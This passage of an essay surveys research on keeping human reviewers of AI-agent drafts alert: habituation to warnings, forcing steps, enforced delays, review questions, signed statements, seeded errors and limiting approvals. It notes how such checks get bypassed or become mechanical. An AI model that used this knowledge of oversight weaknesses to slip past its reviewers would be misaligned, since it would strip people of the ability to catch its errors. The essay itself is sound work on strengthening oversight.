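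A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, found that repetition did not weaken the two steps that made people interact with the text. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test for the plain and mouse-swiping pop-ups and found a less reassuring result. The table shows the share of people who followed the new instruction at once.

| Pop-ups seen before the change | Plain, original | Plain, repeated | Swiping, original | Swiping, repeated |
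| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In the repeated test, after 20 pop-ups, people were still more likely to notice the change if they had to swipe (37%, compared with 15%). But the share of swipers who noticed was about a third lower than after one pop-up, and chance would rarely produce a drop that large. Over the 20 pop-ups, the median time people took with the swiping version fell from 32 seconds to under 5, so they had evidently learned to swipe quickly.

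Changing a warning's appearance also slows habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) describes a three-week field experiment in which 102 people downloaded and rated phone apps, and saw about five permission warnings each weekday. More than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, which people were supposed to refuse. Refusals of risky apps fell from 87% to 55% when the warning's design stayed the same, but only to 76% when it kept changing. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan et al., 2015) found a similar advantage for changing designs using brain scans and mouse movements.

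Some of the decline may have come from people sensibly concluding that the apps were harmless, since nothing bad happened when they ignored the warnings. But that was true of both designs, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

These results support asking the manager to retype a few important values, such as a new contract date, and to accept other changes in groups. The request to retype should look different from routine requests, because habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to a warning that resembles them. But the diff itself should keep the same layout every week so that the manager can read it quickly and accurately. In the study of interface habits, disrupting a habit removed much of the speed and accuracy people had gained.

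### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People can also form their own judgment first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this alongside two other forcing steps in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

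In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The results below are for questions the AI got wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
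| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient and best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Bad advice made people less accurate at picking the ingredient, and the forcing steps recovered slightly less than half of that loss. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another.

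Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people made the best complete decision 33% of the time with a forcing step and 35% without one. The steps made people more resistant to bad advice but not more accurate overall. They are better suited to work where accepting one error is much worse than doing a little extra checking.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though chance could explain those two differences. The paper's abstract reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. However, the individual designs did not differ significantly on either measure, so the evidence for that ranking is weaker than the abstract suggests.

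The researchers also used a short questionnaire to check whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the rate of correct ingredient choices from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. On the complete decision, the first group improved from 2% to 11%, while the second went from 3% to 6%, which may be chance. Forcing steps may therefore protect a company less when its reviewers are less inclined to think hard.

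The manager can't write the whole report before reading the agent's version, but they could take a minute to list what should have changed: new sales figures, one late order delivered, no changes to contracts. The altered date would then contradict the list, and an order missing from the diff would also stand out. The step becomes mechanical if the manager pastes in last week's list.

Deciding first can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis and did little for those who had. Forcing steps also don't always reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three such steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

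### Enforced delays

A delay keeps the approval button inactive for a set time. If the changed words take 36 seconds to read, software could block approval for that long. This would stop the manager from approving the draft before there has been time to read the changes, but the manager could answer an email during the delay instead of reading them.

Buçinca and colleagues tested a 30-second wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, when people could work on the problem themselves. A wait after the draft appears gives them less reason to think. In the pop-up experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, 59% of people noticed the new instruction when a moving highlight led to the line and a delay followed, but the highlight may account for part of that result.

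Longer delays can also put people off harmless requests. In a third experiment by the same team, 57% of people granted a game a harmless permission through a plain dialog. That fell to 36% when the dialog had the highlight and a five-second delay, and to 24% when the delay was ten seconds. The share who granted a dangerous permission fell from 51% to 27% and then 19%, so the extra five seconds did not clearly help people distinguish dangerous permissions from harmless ones. The groups with delays had fewer than 40 people each.

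The burden also depends on how often people must wait. A 36-second delay is trivial once a week, but 50 such delays in a programming session add up to half an hour.

### Questions about the change

Software can require reviewers to answer questions before they approve a draft or merge code. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI-written plans and the drafts that followed from them. Each of 214 people reviewed five pairs of plans and drafts, for tasks such as analysing product reviews or tidying meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

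One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than the "what if" group. But no group differed significantly from the control group, so the simple comparisons don't establish that either question is better than none.

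A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, is hard to reconcile with the simple comparisons. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the simple comparisons, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of giving accurate feedback are less than half the control group's (0.45 times). The adjustment exactly reverses the ranking of all four groups, and also reverses which tasks people found harder, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the results as consistent. One plausible explanation is that the adjusted analysis estimated the odds of inaccurate feedback. If so, the question more than doubled the odds of an accurate response, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

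Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, although it did worse. Neither question had a right answer, so a person in a hurry could click any option and continue.

Factual questions are harder to answer without reading the work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes four multiple-choice questions for each piece of code, covering its purpose, its structure, what it does when it runs and how to maintain it. People had two to three minutes to answer, which discouraged them from putting off reading the code until the quiz. The researchers used these questions to measure understanding, not to decide whether anyone could merge the code. If each question had four options, someone guessing would get all four right about once in 256 attempts, but with unlimited retries they could soon pass without reading the code.

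The wording of the question also affects whether the manager checks the source. They can answer "When does the Hale contract end?" by copying "May" from the draft, so it is better to ask "What end date does the signed contract give?", which directs them to the contract itself. The agent should not write the answer key, because it could repeat its own mistake. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns similarly about tests and code that come from the same model context. Reviewers could also paste the question into another AI system, and would then be approving two AI outputs without checking either.

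### Signed statements of review

A signed statement commits reviewers to a specific claim, such as "I compared every changed date with its source." Signing takes seconds, though the check itself may take minutes. The statement is meant to make reviewers more careful because someone may hold them to it.

The evidence for requiring a response is indirect. Busse and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study in which an email program told people that others could read their answers to its warnings. The warnings resisted habituation, but they also changed with the context, so the threat of an audit may not fully explain this. Busse and colleagues consider the method unrealistic in many settings because auditing the answers adds work.

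In their main experiment, with 1,236 people, some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each properly signed message they opened, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they opened one from an unknown signer. These participants' rate of wrong responses was 12 to 14 percentage points lower than that of people with no money at stake. A reviewer's signature on a draft probably needs some consequence too, such as a colleague checking a few signed drafts each month. Without one, reviewers soon sign a standard sentence out of habit, as part of clicking "Approve".

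Programmers already ask for something similar from people who submit AI-written code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 59.5% of those who described their safeguards asked for things such as a human explanation, disclosure of AI use and a clear human owner before they would review. A named owner gives the reviewer someone to question, but a signature can also shift the blame to a manager who had no time to check the work.

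### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Requiring a response does little to keep reviewers alert when errors are rare. The manager can answer every question honestly and still stop expecting to find a serious mistake.

Airport baggage screeners have the same problem. When targets are rare, people search less and become more reluctant to report anything, so they detect fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

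Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of real luggage. Many countries require it, and it also helps identify screeners who miss too many threats, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Judging by the experiments on rare targets, frequent planted threats should make screeners search longer and report more, which would raise both detections and false alarms. For the manager, a false alarm means spending a few minutes checking a date that turns out to be right.

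Seeded errors, known errors planted in drafts, would also measure the manager's detection rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20. The detection rate is 60%, but 20 errors is a small sample. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of seeded errors and z = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval (Wilson's) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives roughly 39% to 78%, so the reviewer may be missing most errors or only about a fifth of them. Narrowing the margin to about ten percentage points either way would take more than 90 seeded errors.

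The rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the reviewer found six real errors in the same drafts, and real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, the drafts contained about 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 real errors, so about four remain. The ends of the interval give a range of about two to nine remaining errors.

If every tenth draft contained a planted error, a manager who reviews one report a week would need almost four years to see 20 planted errors. Twenty managers would together see that many in ten weeks, but the result would describe the group, not each manager. Planting several errors in each draft would be faster but would probably overstate how well people check ordinary drafts.

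A version for draft review would need several safeguards:

- **Removal.** The seeded copy must stay separate from the file that goes to the directors and from the one the agent edits next. Otherwise the agent could build on the false date. After the review, the software should reveal the seeded error and confirm that the outgoing version doesn't contain it.
- **Disclosure.** Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when or where. They should also know whether it will use the results to judge them. If it punishes every miss, reviewers have a reason to flag everything, so it must count false alarms too.
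- **Realism.** Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that visual flaws and implausible scenarios could make planted threats less effective. In a report, absurd sales figures would train the manager to look for absurd figures. Past mistakes, such as a plausible wrong date or a missing order, make better models.

If the software plants an error only in the new draft, the diff will mark it. To test whether the manager still reads unmarked text, the software has to plant the same error in both versions it displays.

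### Asking for fewer approvals

All these measures add work to each approval. A question that takes two minutes to answer adds 100 minutes over 50 approvals and ten minutes over five. It may be better to ask for fewer approvals and reserve careful human review for consequential changes, such as those that commit money, affect a contract or are hard to reverse.

Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they required extra human review for high-risk changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. *AI-driven Software Development* recommends human approval especially for changes that affect security, a program's overall structure or systems close to live use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also proposes adding friction at critical decision points.

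Requiring approval for only some drafts can help the manager catch more serious errors. Suppose the manager catches 20% of serious errors when every draft needs approval, but 60% of those in the drafts they review when only a fifth need it. If a filter sends the manager drafts containing a share s of all serious errors, the manager catches 0.6s of the total, which is more than 20% when s is more than a third. If s is 90%, the manager catches 54%.

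The filter also makes errors more common among the drafts the manager sees. If 2% of all drafts contain a serious error and the selected fifth includes 90% of those, 9% of the selected drafts contain one. Fewer requests may also weaken habituation. In the field experiment by Vance et al., people were more likely to refuse risky apps after at least a day without warnings, although that result is significant only in a one-sided test.

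These detection rates are assumptions, and nobody in the example reads the errors that the filter misses. Automatic filters can work well, as Anthropic's classifier did in its test of dangerous commands, but someone still needs to check a random sample of what they let through.

People can also misjudge what is consequential. Developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reviewed code for live systems more strictly than internal or experimental code. This is reasonable until the experimental code goes live. Similarly, an internal report that nobody checked closely could become the basis for a customer's contract, so software should prompt reviewers to check a document again when its use changes.

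### The risk that people bypass review

The main objection to forcing steps is that they can lead people to avoid review altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks bypassed. A manager who has to retype 12 sales figures every Monday might ask for the drafts to be sent automatically, and then nobody would see the contract date. Paid participants in an experiment have little opportunity to avoid review, so the experiments probably overstate how well forcing steps would work in an office.

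One reply is that people who bypass a required response would often have approved the draft without reading it anyway. A recorded bypass at least shows that nobody reviewed the draft, whereas a careless click looks like a real approval. This is only partly convincing because even careless reviewers catch some errors that would be missed if they bypassed the step.

Limiting what a bypass can do is safer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of respondents restricted their agents' access. The manager's company could let the agent send routine sales figures without approval but block a report with a changed contract term until someone confirms the change.

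The step should also make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with AI suggestions. Partial explanations, meant to make them think, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. For a changed contract date, the software could open the signed contract at the right clause beside the diff and ask the manager to enter the date from that clause. The manager could do this in a few seconds, faster than if they had to find the contract.
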